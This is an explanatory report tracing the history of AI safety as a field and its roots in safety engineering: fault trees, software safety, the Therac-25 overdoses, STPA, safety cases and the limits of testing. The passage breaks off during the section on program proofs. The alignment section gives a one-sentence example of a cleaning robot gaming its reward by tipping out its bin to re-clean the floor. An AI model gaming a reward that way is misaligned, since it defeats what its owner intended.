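# How long AI safety has been a serious research field, and how its history overlaps with safety engineering

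## What the question asks, and what would count as an answer

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds machines to do things like recognise faces, drive cars and write text. The dates usually given for when it became a serious field are about sixty years apart.

Some people date the start of AI safety to the 1950s and 1960s, when a few mathematicians warned that machines smarter than their makers might escape human control. Others date it to the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers worked on preventing software, including AI software, from killing people. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) suggest in *AI Safety for Everyone* that recent attention to human extinction has overshadowed decades of this engineering work. A third possible date is about 2010, when the field got its name, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims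 to have introduced. The latest common date is about 2015, when researchers in machine learning, the part of AI in which programs learn from examples, began to accept safety as part of their own field.

These answers are sometimes compatible. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace AI safety back to safety engineering, citing work from 1984 onwards, and write in the same sentence that the field took formal shape only from the mid-2010s. Both claims can be true because a field can draw on work that is older than the field itself. Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "safety", "AI safety" and "field".

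### Safety, hazards and reliability

Safety engineering is the discipline that finds the ways an engineered system could cause harm, and then designs, tests and manages the system to prevent them. Engineers also call it system safety, especially when they study a machine together with its operators and surroundings. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write that safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and suggest ways to reduce the total risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes a definition from the International AI Safety Report, a research review written to inform governments. That definition includes management, and covers organisational structures and human factors as well as hardware and software.

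A hazard is a state of a system that, in the wrong circumstances, leads to an accident. For example, suppose an office paper shredder starts by itself whenever something touches the slot. The hazard is live blades under a slot wide enough for a child's finger, and the accident happens when a child puts a finger in. The maker cannot control when children visit the office, but it can make the slot narrower.

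Reliability is the probability that a system will do what its makers specified for a stated time. The shredder can be very reliable, starting every time for ten years and shredding whatever enters the slot, and still shred a finger with no part broken or worn. A shredder that doesn't start is unreliable but hurts nobody. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, makes the same distinction, using reliability for whether a system performs its intended function and safety for whether it causes unintended harm.

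A little arithmetic shows why the two can come apart. The chance that a shredder injures someone over ten years is

P(injury) = P(works) × P(injury if it works) + P(fails) × P(injury if it fails).

Suppose that 99 in 100 shredders keep working, that one in 1,000 working shredders injures someone, and that a broken shredder injures nobody. The chance of injury is 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00099. If the maker improves the motor so that 999 in 1,000 keep working, the chance of injury rises to 0.000999, so the product is more reliable but very slightly less safe.

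Component failures matter far more in an airliner than in the shredder, since a failed engine or rudder can kill everyone on board, so much of an airliner's safety depends on reliability. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes how commercial aviation traces each hazard to particular components and gives each component a reliability target. She attributes part of the method's success to airliner designs changing slowly, which lets engineers learn from past accidents. But she argues that safety and reliability are not the same. Some hazards involve no failure, some failures create no hazard, and serious accidents have happened while every component met its specification. Preventing hazards can even conflict with preventing failures. For example, a sensor that stops the shredder's motor when it detects skin will also sometimes stop it unnecessarily.

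Reliability depends on a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, but safety does not, or not in the same way. *CSCI 441*, a software engineering course at Fort Hays State University, teaches that a safe system cannot cause damage whether or not it conforms to its specification, and gives an insulin overdose as an example of an accident. A pump could deliver exactly the specified dose and still cause that overdose if whoever wrote the specification forgot that patients sometimes skip meals.

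Defining a system's purpose and assessing whether the finished system works as specified are separate jobs, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists them separately for AI. Even the most careful assessment of the insulin pump against its specification would not have revealed the missing meal.

### What people mean by "AI safety"

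AI makes specification harder, but how much depends on the kind of AI. Rule-based AI follows rules that people wrote. A medical program might contain the rule that a patient who takes one drug must not receive another, and a doctor can read that rule and object to it. In machine learning, programmers supply examples instead of writing rules. The examples might be photographs of streets with the pedestrians marked, and a procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's output fits the examples. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) recounts how researchers moved AI away from symbolic and logical reasoning, partly towards learning methods inspired by biology.

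People often use machine learning to recognise things such as pedestrians because they cannot describe them in terms of pixels. They can still specify that a car must not hit pedestrians, but they don't have a complete description of a pedestrian against which to check the part of the program that recognises them. That part also has no readable rule for a safety engineer to inspect.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Bo and colleagues add that researchers often express those intentions mathematically, and this can go wrong. For example, if a cleaning robot earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up, it can score well by tipping out its own bin and cleaning the same floor again, which isn't what its owner wanted.

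An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think an AI system that is more capable than people and pursues the wrong goal could cause either.

That worry gives "AI safety" its narrow sense, research on preventing catastrophe from very capable AI. In the broad sense, the term covers research on preventing any harm from AI systems, including bias against women in a hiring program. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the broad sense the Safety Conception and the narrow one the Catastrophic Conception, and they note that writers move between the two. For example, the Wikipedia article on AI safety first defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. They also describe an Engineering Conception, on which work belongs to AI safety to the extent that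 it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Much research that aims to reduce harm would not qualify, including most philosophy and most proposals for regulation, because it does not use those methods.

The choice among these meanings strongly affects which past work counts as AI safety. An engineer who ran a hazard analysis on a rule-based program for a hospital in 1985 would be doing AI safety in the broad sense and on the Engineering Conception, but not in the narrow sense. A philosopher who argued in 1965 that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity would be doing AI safety in the narrow sense, and therefore also in the broad sense, but not on the Engineering Conception.

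Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, and which of them are heard as experts in political discussions of the subject. A history of AI safety that starts in 2010 leaves out many engineers.

### Five marks of a serious research field

The word "field" is even less precise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take it as clear that AI safety is a discipline, but they use "discipline" and "field" interchangeably for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers with a shared subject. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond treat the field as something still to be established in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that grew out of a January 2023 workshop. The first obstacle they name is that nobody has settled what a safe AI system is, whereas in aerospace and medicine, they say, people can define safety fairly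 well and measure it.

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* called AI safety "nascent" in 2021 and noted that it had no independent conference. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), an article on the role social workers could play in AI, says the name for the concern has changed from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, and takes that instability as one sign that the communities involved have not yet consolidated as disciplines.

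These verdicts fall within about five years of one another. They disagree mainly because each rests on a different test (a community, a definition, a conference, or a stable name). The term "serious research field" combines at least five criteria, each judged by a different kind of evidence. This report considers them separately, using its own grouping rather than any one sociologist's.

1. Recognised researchers state the problem in print. A dated publication is enough, provided that colleagues already took its author seriously.
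2. There are methods and results that others build on. The evidence is a technique that turns up in somebody else's work, and citations are a rougher guide to the same thing.
3. People earn their living at it. Posts, grants and funded students show this.
4. It has a name, and journals or conferences where people present work under that name.
5. The parent discipline and governments accept it. Ordinary departments hire for it, the main conferences publish it, and official standards or laws refer to it.

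Studies of how disciplines form give good reason to keep these marks apart. Heinze, Heiberger and Riebling (2013) used citation networks to trace the research that followed two Nobel Prize-winning contributions, the scanning tunnelling microscope and the discovery of buckminsterfullerenes (hollow molecules of carbon). They argue that scientific growth of this kind does not necessarily lead to a new specialty. A subject can therefore have plenty of the second mark without ever acquiring the fourth.

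Winning money and acceptance takes different work from doing research. In *Field Formation in Intellectual Networks*, Habinek (2016) studied the life sciences in Germany between 1770 and 1890. He argues that a successful discipline must organise its own members and also become part of the activities of universities and other disciplines, and that its scientists share an interest in winning support from patrons and the lay public.

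Scott Frickel found something similar in genetic toxicology, the study of substances that damage genes. His book, which Little (2019) discusses in *The sociology of scientific discipline formation*, treats building a discipline as a political process of making alliances, defining roles and allocating resources. Geneticists led the campaign, scientists from more than thirty disciplines and departments joined it, and environmental activists gave it momentum. The campaign produced institutions, professional roles and laboratory practices, though less than some participants had hoped for.

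Bettencourt and Kaiser, in *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, concede that fields are difficult to define but report a general sense that they go through similar stages. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* describes one such sequence. A new idea develops in a loose group of scientists who talk to one another. The group becomes a denser network, which takes on students and may publish a programme. The network becomes a cluster once its members become self-conscious about who talks to whom.

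Many specialties may roughly follow that sequence, but it isn't safe to assume that any particular one did. Little stresses how much depends on the interests of funders, journals and departments, and therefore on chance. System safety did not follow the sequence either. According to Leveson, the term may date from a 1954 paper, when engineers still had few techniques that it could describe.

Chemistry shows how long a field can take to form. Robert Boyle's *The Sceptical Chymist*, published in 1661, used experiments to attack the accepted theories of what substances consist of. That clearly counts as a recognised researcher stating a problem in print. Lasting chemistry journals appeared only after 1780, more than a century later, in France and Germany and eventually in England. Even then, a chemist could hardly count on a career in chemistry. Around 1750, a German professor might still be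 promoted from a chair in the philosophical faculty to an unrelated chair in medicine. The reformed German universities of the early nineteenth century tied posts to single disciplines, and from about 1850 a scientist there could expect to advance through posts at different universities without leaving the subject.

So two historians who agree on every fact can still date chemistry differently: one who accepts the first mark can date it to 1661, while one who requires regular careers would date it to about 1850. AI safety is even harder to date because each mark may have one date in the broad sense of the term and another in the narrow sense.

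## System safety and software safety, from missiles to medical machines

Engineers had methods for studying dangerous machines before most of those machines contained computers. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) dates safety engineering back at least 70 years, to about 1950. The US military did much of the early work because it was buying missiles and aircraft too dangerous and expensive to improve by waiting for accidents.

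### From missiles to chemical plants

Histories of the subject usually begin with failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure. An engineer lists the parts of a system, writes down each way a part can fail, and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. For a shredder with a skin sensor, one line might read "sensor wire breaks; motor keeps running when a finger enters the slot". The method covers single failures thoroughly but handles combinations badly, because a machine with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000 pairs of parts, too many for anyone to go through.

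A fault tree shows which combinations of events could cause an accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, devised the method in about 1962 for the Minuteman, a nuclear missile. They picked an event that must not happen, such as a launch nobody had ordered, and worked backwards to its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all happen together. The engineer then traces each cause back to its own causes, stopping at events simple enough to have a known failure rate, such as a resistor burning out.

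Here is a very small fault tree, with invented numbers. A radiation machine overdoses a patient if its software puts a part in the wrong position and a hardware interlock also fails. An interlock is a device that stops a machine from running in a dangerous state, like the switch that cuts off a microwave oven when someone opens the door. Suppose the software makes the error in 1 of every 10,000 treatments, and the interlock is out of order in 1 of every 1,000. An overdose needs both, so the engineer multiplies:

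P(overdose) = 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

Hospitals that together give 100,000 treatments a year would expect one overdose a century. If the manufacturer leaves out the interlock, the chance of an overdose per treatment rises to 1 in 10,000, and the same hospitals would expect ten a year, even though the software is unchanged.

Multiplying the probabilities only works if the two failures are independent. Suppose a power surge causes both once in a million treatments. That adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the probability of an overdose, which makes it eleven times the figure calculated from the tree. Engineers call a surge like this a common cause, and they can easily miss it when they study each branch separately.

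In 1969 the US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, a standard that required its contractors to run a system safety programme from the design stage onwards. System safety engineers prefer to design a hazard out, then to add a safety device, then to add warnings, and last to rely on training and procedures. For the shredder, they would try a narrower slot first, then a skin sensor, then a sign telling parents to watch their children. By 1969, system safety had a name, methods, paid posts and government backing, at least in American defence work.

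Other industries developed methods for their own kinds of accidents. Engineers at ICI, a British chemical company, began to use hazard and operability studies in the 1960s. In these studies, a team goes through the drawings of a plant pipe by pipe and applies a short list of words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow in each one. Considering "reverse" might help somebody notice that a failed pump would let a chemical run back into the water supply. Nuclear engineers relied on several barriers between the fuel and the public, so that no single failure would release radiation. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report, used fault trees on a large scale to estimate the chance of serious reactor accidents. Three years later, a review committee concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its numbers.

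### What software safety added to the search for bugs

These methods didn't suit software well. Engineers can measure how often resistors burn out, but a program doesn't wear out, and a mistake will produce the same wrong result every time the same conditions arise. Uber (1988) wrote in *Software System Safety*, a report for NASA, that formal safety analyses had historically ignored the hazards software could create, and that proven methods for designing, analysing and measuring software safety did not yet exist.

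Uber's main example is the Space Shuttle. Four of its computers ran the same flight program, so the crew could continue the mission after losing one and still get home after losing two. This protected them from broken computers, but a mistake in the program could stop all four at once, so NASA added a fifth computer with a separately written program. Twenty minutes before the first planned orbital launch, in April 1981, the fifth computer failed to start up properly. The mistake was in the main program. About a year earlier, after much of the testing, someone had increased a number for an unrelated reason, which made it possible for the two programs to get out of step. Adding the backup had therefore helped cause the problem that delayed the launch. Uber questioned whether NASA might have done better to spend the money on designing and testing the main program.

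Nancy Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, had been working on software hazards for several years when her 1986 survey, *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*, brought the ideas of system safety to programmers. A programmer looking for bugs compares what a program does with its specification. Leveson instead started with the hazards of the whole system and worked out which actions of the software could contribute to them. Software can behave dangerously while meeting its specification, and many bugs, such as a misspelt word on a screen, don't affect safety.

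Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, described a case of the latter. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, and its programmers had instructions to make it hold all its settings and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, just after the computer had added catalyst to the reactor and started to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the flow where it was, as specified. While the operators looked into the gearbox, the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. As with the insulin pump, the mistake was in the specification.

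One of Leveson's techniques was to apply fault trees to software. The analyst starts at an instruction that could do harm, such as the one that turns on a radiation beam, and assumes that it has run at a dangerous moment. The analyst works backwards through the code to find what must have been true for that to happen. If those conditions contradict one another, the accident can't happen that way; otherwise, the programmer can add a check. This is much less work than proving the whole program correct, but it depends on somebody having thought of the hazard and on the hardware behaving as the analyst assumes.

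In February 1986, *Building Safe Software* (Leveson, 1986) described a collection of these techniques and tools, called Murphy, as still under investigation. By July 1987 there was enough material to teach, and *Software Safety* (Leveson, 1987) set out a curriculum module with funding from the Department of Defense. Uber's assessment a year later suggests that little of this had become routine. He also noted that NASA required artificial intelligence in its planned space station, and he expected the technology to add new kinds of safety problems.

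### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

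The Therac-25 produced a beam of electrons and could treat patients in two ways. For tumours near the skin, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deeper tumours, it used a beam with about 100 times the current. These electrons hit a target, producing X-rays, and a cone-shaped metal filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. In a third position, it held only a mirror and a light to help staff line up the patient beforehand. The main hazard was therefore that the machine would fire the full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

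An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and left more of the job to software. A single programmer had written that software over several years, partly by adapting code from the older machines. When AECL drew up a fault tree in March 1983, it assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. It assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, with no justification.

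The table below lists the six accidents as Leveson and Turner reconstruct them. A normal single dose is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
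| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip | Blamed a faulty switch, which it could not get to fail again |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with scarring and a minor disability | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of complications five months later | Said that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
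| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill with cancer | Found a second software fault |

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings. AECL had added that shortcut because operators complained that entering the data took too long. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient had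 felt a burning shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out the cause with the operator, who had run the machine both times. The fault appeared only if she made the correction quickly. Once she had filled in the form, the software took about eight seconds to set some magnets, and for most of that time it did not register changes to the treatment type. A separate part of the program did register the change and moved the turntable. A fast typist could therefore end up with the turntable set for electrons and the beam set for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

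The Therac-20 had the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using his machine, and that the problem went away as they gained experience. The students were triggering the error by editing their entries in odd ways. Separate circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses. This is about as close as real accidents come to the invented fault tree above, because both machines had the same software error but only one had an interlock.

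The second Yakima accident came from a different fault. While the operator was setting up a treatment, the software repeatedly ran a test and added one to a counter each time. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold at most 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, and a full-strength beam came on with only the mirror in the way. An analyst using Leveson's software fault trees would have worked back from "beam on, turntable wrong" to "counter is zero", but might still have missed how the counter could reach zero. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused the first three accidents, but an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, thought the counter fault had probably caused the one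 in Hamilton.

AECL had several chances to stop the series of accidents. After Hamilton it improved the switch and told hospitals that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement over the old system, although it had told the FDA that it could not be sure what caused the accident. Canadian regulators asked it to make the machine shut down fully after certain faults, so that operators could not just press "P" to continue. AECL instead reduced the number of times they could do so from five to three. A consultant for the clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not fit one. It also told staff at Yakima that no similar injuries had occurred, which was false, and they stopped looking for a machine fault.

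Regulators also lacked information. Hospitals did not have to report accidents to the FDA, and a study by Congress's auditors found that the agency heard about fewer than 1 in 100 of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. After Tyler, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. It declared the machine defective and rejected several versions of AECL's repair plan, partly because the company had no proper test plan for the software. The second Yakima accident happened during these exchanges, and an AECL manager said the planned changes would have prevented it. The two governments then had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, from February to August 1987. The final plan included hardware that could stop the beam independently of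 the software.

Leveson and Turner argue that fixing the two bugs would not have made the Therac-25 safe, since complex software nearly always contains another bug. They put more weight on AECL's confidence in its software, the missing interlocks, the unrealistic risk figures and the failure to follow up on reports. They also warn that the case is unusual, because most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in the requirements, as at Kletz's reactor, rather than from coding errors.

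The accidents also show that although system safety was a serious field by 1985, a company could still build a dangerous machine without using much of it. The US military already required its contractors to record and track hazards, but Leveson and Turner found this less common elsewhere. They quote Frank Houston of the FDA, who said that much life-critical software came from small firms, especially medical device makers, of the kind that resisted or did not know the principles of system safety or software engineering.

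In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson reported that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which can undo much of their benefit. If the same program positions the turntable and operates the interlock, a single mistake can defeat both, and the chance of an overdose may be much nearer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 10 million.

### Accidents as problems of control

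Leveson came to think that the problem was more basic than poor fault trees. A fault tree is good at finding accidents that start with a failure. Her 2011 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when the people and devices meant to keep a system within safe limits do not do so.

A thermostat shows how control can go wrong even when no part fails. It needs a target temperature, a way to turn the heating on and off, and a reading of how warm the room is. If the owner hangs it above the radiator, it will switch off the heating while the rest of the room is still cold. The thermostat and the radiator both work, but the thermostat is responding to the temperature of the air above the radiator instead of the temperature of the room.

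Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident. Its four steps might go like this for the Therac-25, with a good deal of hindsight.

1. The analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is injury to a patient, and one hazard is a full-strength beam with the turntable out of place. From this they derive a constraint: the beam must stay off unless the turntable is in the right position.

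2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The software controls the beam and the turntable, and receives signals from switches and radiation detectors. The operator controls the software and watches a screen. Higher up, AECL can change the design and regulators can order a recall, but both depend on reports from hospitals.

3. They go through each command and work out when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller doesn't give a command that is needed, gives one that causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Turning on the beam with only the mirror in place is an example of the second. A recall that arrives after the next accident is an example of the third.

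4. They look for reasons why someone or something might give the unsafe command. The operator at Tyler pressed "P" because the screen showed a dose that was much too low. The detectors could not measure such an intense beam, and once it overwhelmed them they gave a low reading. Operators had also learned that pauses were harmless, since one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The analysts could then recommend better detectors, or a full reset after every dose fault.

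The fourth step most distinguishes STPA from blaming the operator. Telling her to be more careful would have achieved very little, because she was responding sensibly to the information she had.

STPA doesn't produce a probability, so a manager with money for only one of two safety improvements gets less help from it than from a good fault tree. Leveson would reply that many of those probabilities are worthless for software anyway, and AECL's estimate of one in 100 billion supports her. It is harder to say whether STPA finds more hazards than the older methods. Its supporters have published favourable comparisons, but the result of any hazard analysis depends heavily on who does it, and some engineers in industries such as oil and gas see less difference between STPA and their existing methods than Leveson does.

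### Safety cases

Once hazards have been found, somebody still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Regulators can write detailed rules and inspect for compliance, but British regulators gradually moved towards requiring companies to explain why their own systems are safe. This explanation, called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

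The practice grew out of several accidents. Britain began to license nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and by the mid-1980s operators of the most dangerous plants had to submit written evidence that they had their hazards under control. In 1988 a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator be required to produce a safety case, and regulations introduced this requirement in 1992.

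The main parts of a safety case are a claim, an argument, evidence and context. For a radiation machine, the claim might be that it will never exceed the prescribed dose by more than a tenth. The argument explains why the evidence supports that claim. It might be that an overdose would require a strong beam with the turntable out of position, and that a circuit independent of the software cuts off the beam whenever that happens. The evidence might include tests of the circuit and an inspection of its wiring. The context states where the case applies, for example to one version of the machine, in hospitals that test the circuit every month.

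People tend to overlook a safety case's context, the conditions its argument depends on. An accurate safety case for the Therac-20's software would have listed the machine's hardware interlocks as part of that context. When AECL reused some of that code in the Therac-25, which lacked some of those interlocks, the argument would no longer have held, even for unchanged code.

Leveson is also a prominent critic of safety cases. She argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a machine is safe will probably spend more time on successful tests than on looking for new ways it could hurt someone. Safety engineers traditionally assume instead that the system is dangerous and try to find out how.

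A 2006 accident supports her argument. A Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed serious fire hazards.

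Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them risk cases and making them much shorter, so that people would use them to think about danger. Other defenders point out that other methods are open to bias too. An engineer who wants to finish a project can also hurry through an STPA or tick every box on a checklist, and a written argument at least gives an outsider something specific to challenge. In a version of the safety case developed by John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the engineer lists reasons to doubt each claim, such as "the test circuit may differ from the one in the hospital", and gains confidence in the claim only by ruling them out.

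These replies answer part of the objection. Listing doubts helps if the author wants to find them, but an author under pressure can leave out the ones that are hard to rule out. Who reads the case probably matters more. A reviewer with time, technical knowledge and the power to refuse permission can make up for much of the author's bias, while a reviewer who depends on the author's company for work may not. There is little experimental evidence on how much either safeguard helps, which became more of a problem when AI developers began to borrow the method.

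## Proof and testing in safety-critical software, and their limits

A safety case for an airliner needs evidence about its software. Engineers can get this evidence by running the program many times and counting its failures, or by proving properties of its code mathematically. By the early 1990s, researchers had worked out fairly precisely how much testing can show, and it was far less than airliners require.

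### How long a test would have to run

The usual target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and an aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

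Suppose a program fails at random, r times an hour on average. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−rt),

where exp(−rt) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rt. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r needs a test so long that a program with rate r would pass it only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−rt) to 0.05 makes rt about 3. For a rate of one in a billion hours, t is therefore about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a single failure.

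Testing many copies of a system at once can still take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing would take more than a million years to produce the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

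Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs turn up first, so each fix tends to help less than the one before. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

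Reliability testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could show that it meets the airliner standard in about 16 months. A reactor's emergency shutdown system also acts rarely. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that failure rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case.

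Aviation regulators set no numerical target for software errors and instead gave developers guidelines on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice falls far short of showing that a program meets the billion-hour target. Years of service in airliners and telephone exchanges have since shown that complex software can be very reliable, but the public had already taken the risk by the time that evidence existed.

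Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found it still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

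### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Even if nobody can test one program to that standard, several less reliable programs might reach it together. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. When Knight and Leveson tested the idea in the 1980s, Airbus already used two separately written programs to control some of the A310's wing surfaces. Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs gave different results.

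The case for the method relied on multiplying probabilities, as in a fault tree. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, a rate engineers can check by testing. If the failures are independent, Butler and Finelli calculate, two or more versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. A system that runs once a second would then have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour.

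In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could consult textbooks but not one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of another version, which had already been run on several million.

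Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay in a straight line, more than one student forgot that the middle point might not be the one they had expected. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these errors. Shared teachers did not explain them either, because the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities.

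Littlewood and Strigini describe another, subtler reason for failures to coincide. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. One version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers never met.

The impressive figure for three versions depends on independence. Without it, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing can't settle whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who therefore assumed independence would believe the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it was.

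Other experiments found that extra versions still improved reliability, though by much less than independence would imply. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested one small program and that their result might not extend to others. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. More recently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. Versions written by the same model seem at least as likely to share mistakes as programs written by students at two universities, but confirming this would require measurement.

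### Proving a program correct

Testing samples a program's behaviour, while a proof can cover every possible input. In 1967 the American computer scientist Robert Floyd showed how to attach logical statements to the steps of a flowchart and prove that each followed from the ones before. Two years later the British computer scientist Tony Hoare turned the idea into rules for the text of a program. His basic unit, now known as a Hoare triple, has the form

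{P} C {Q}.

It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q will be true afterwards. Here is a small example, in which ":=" means "becomes":

{counter ≥ 0} counter := counter + 1 {counter > 0}.

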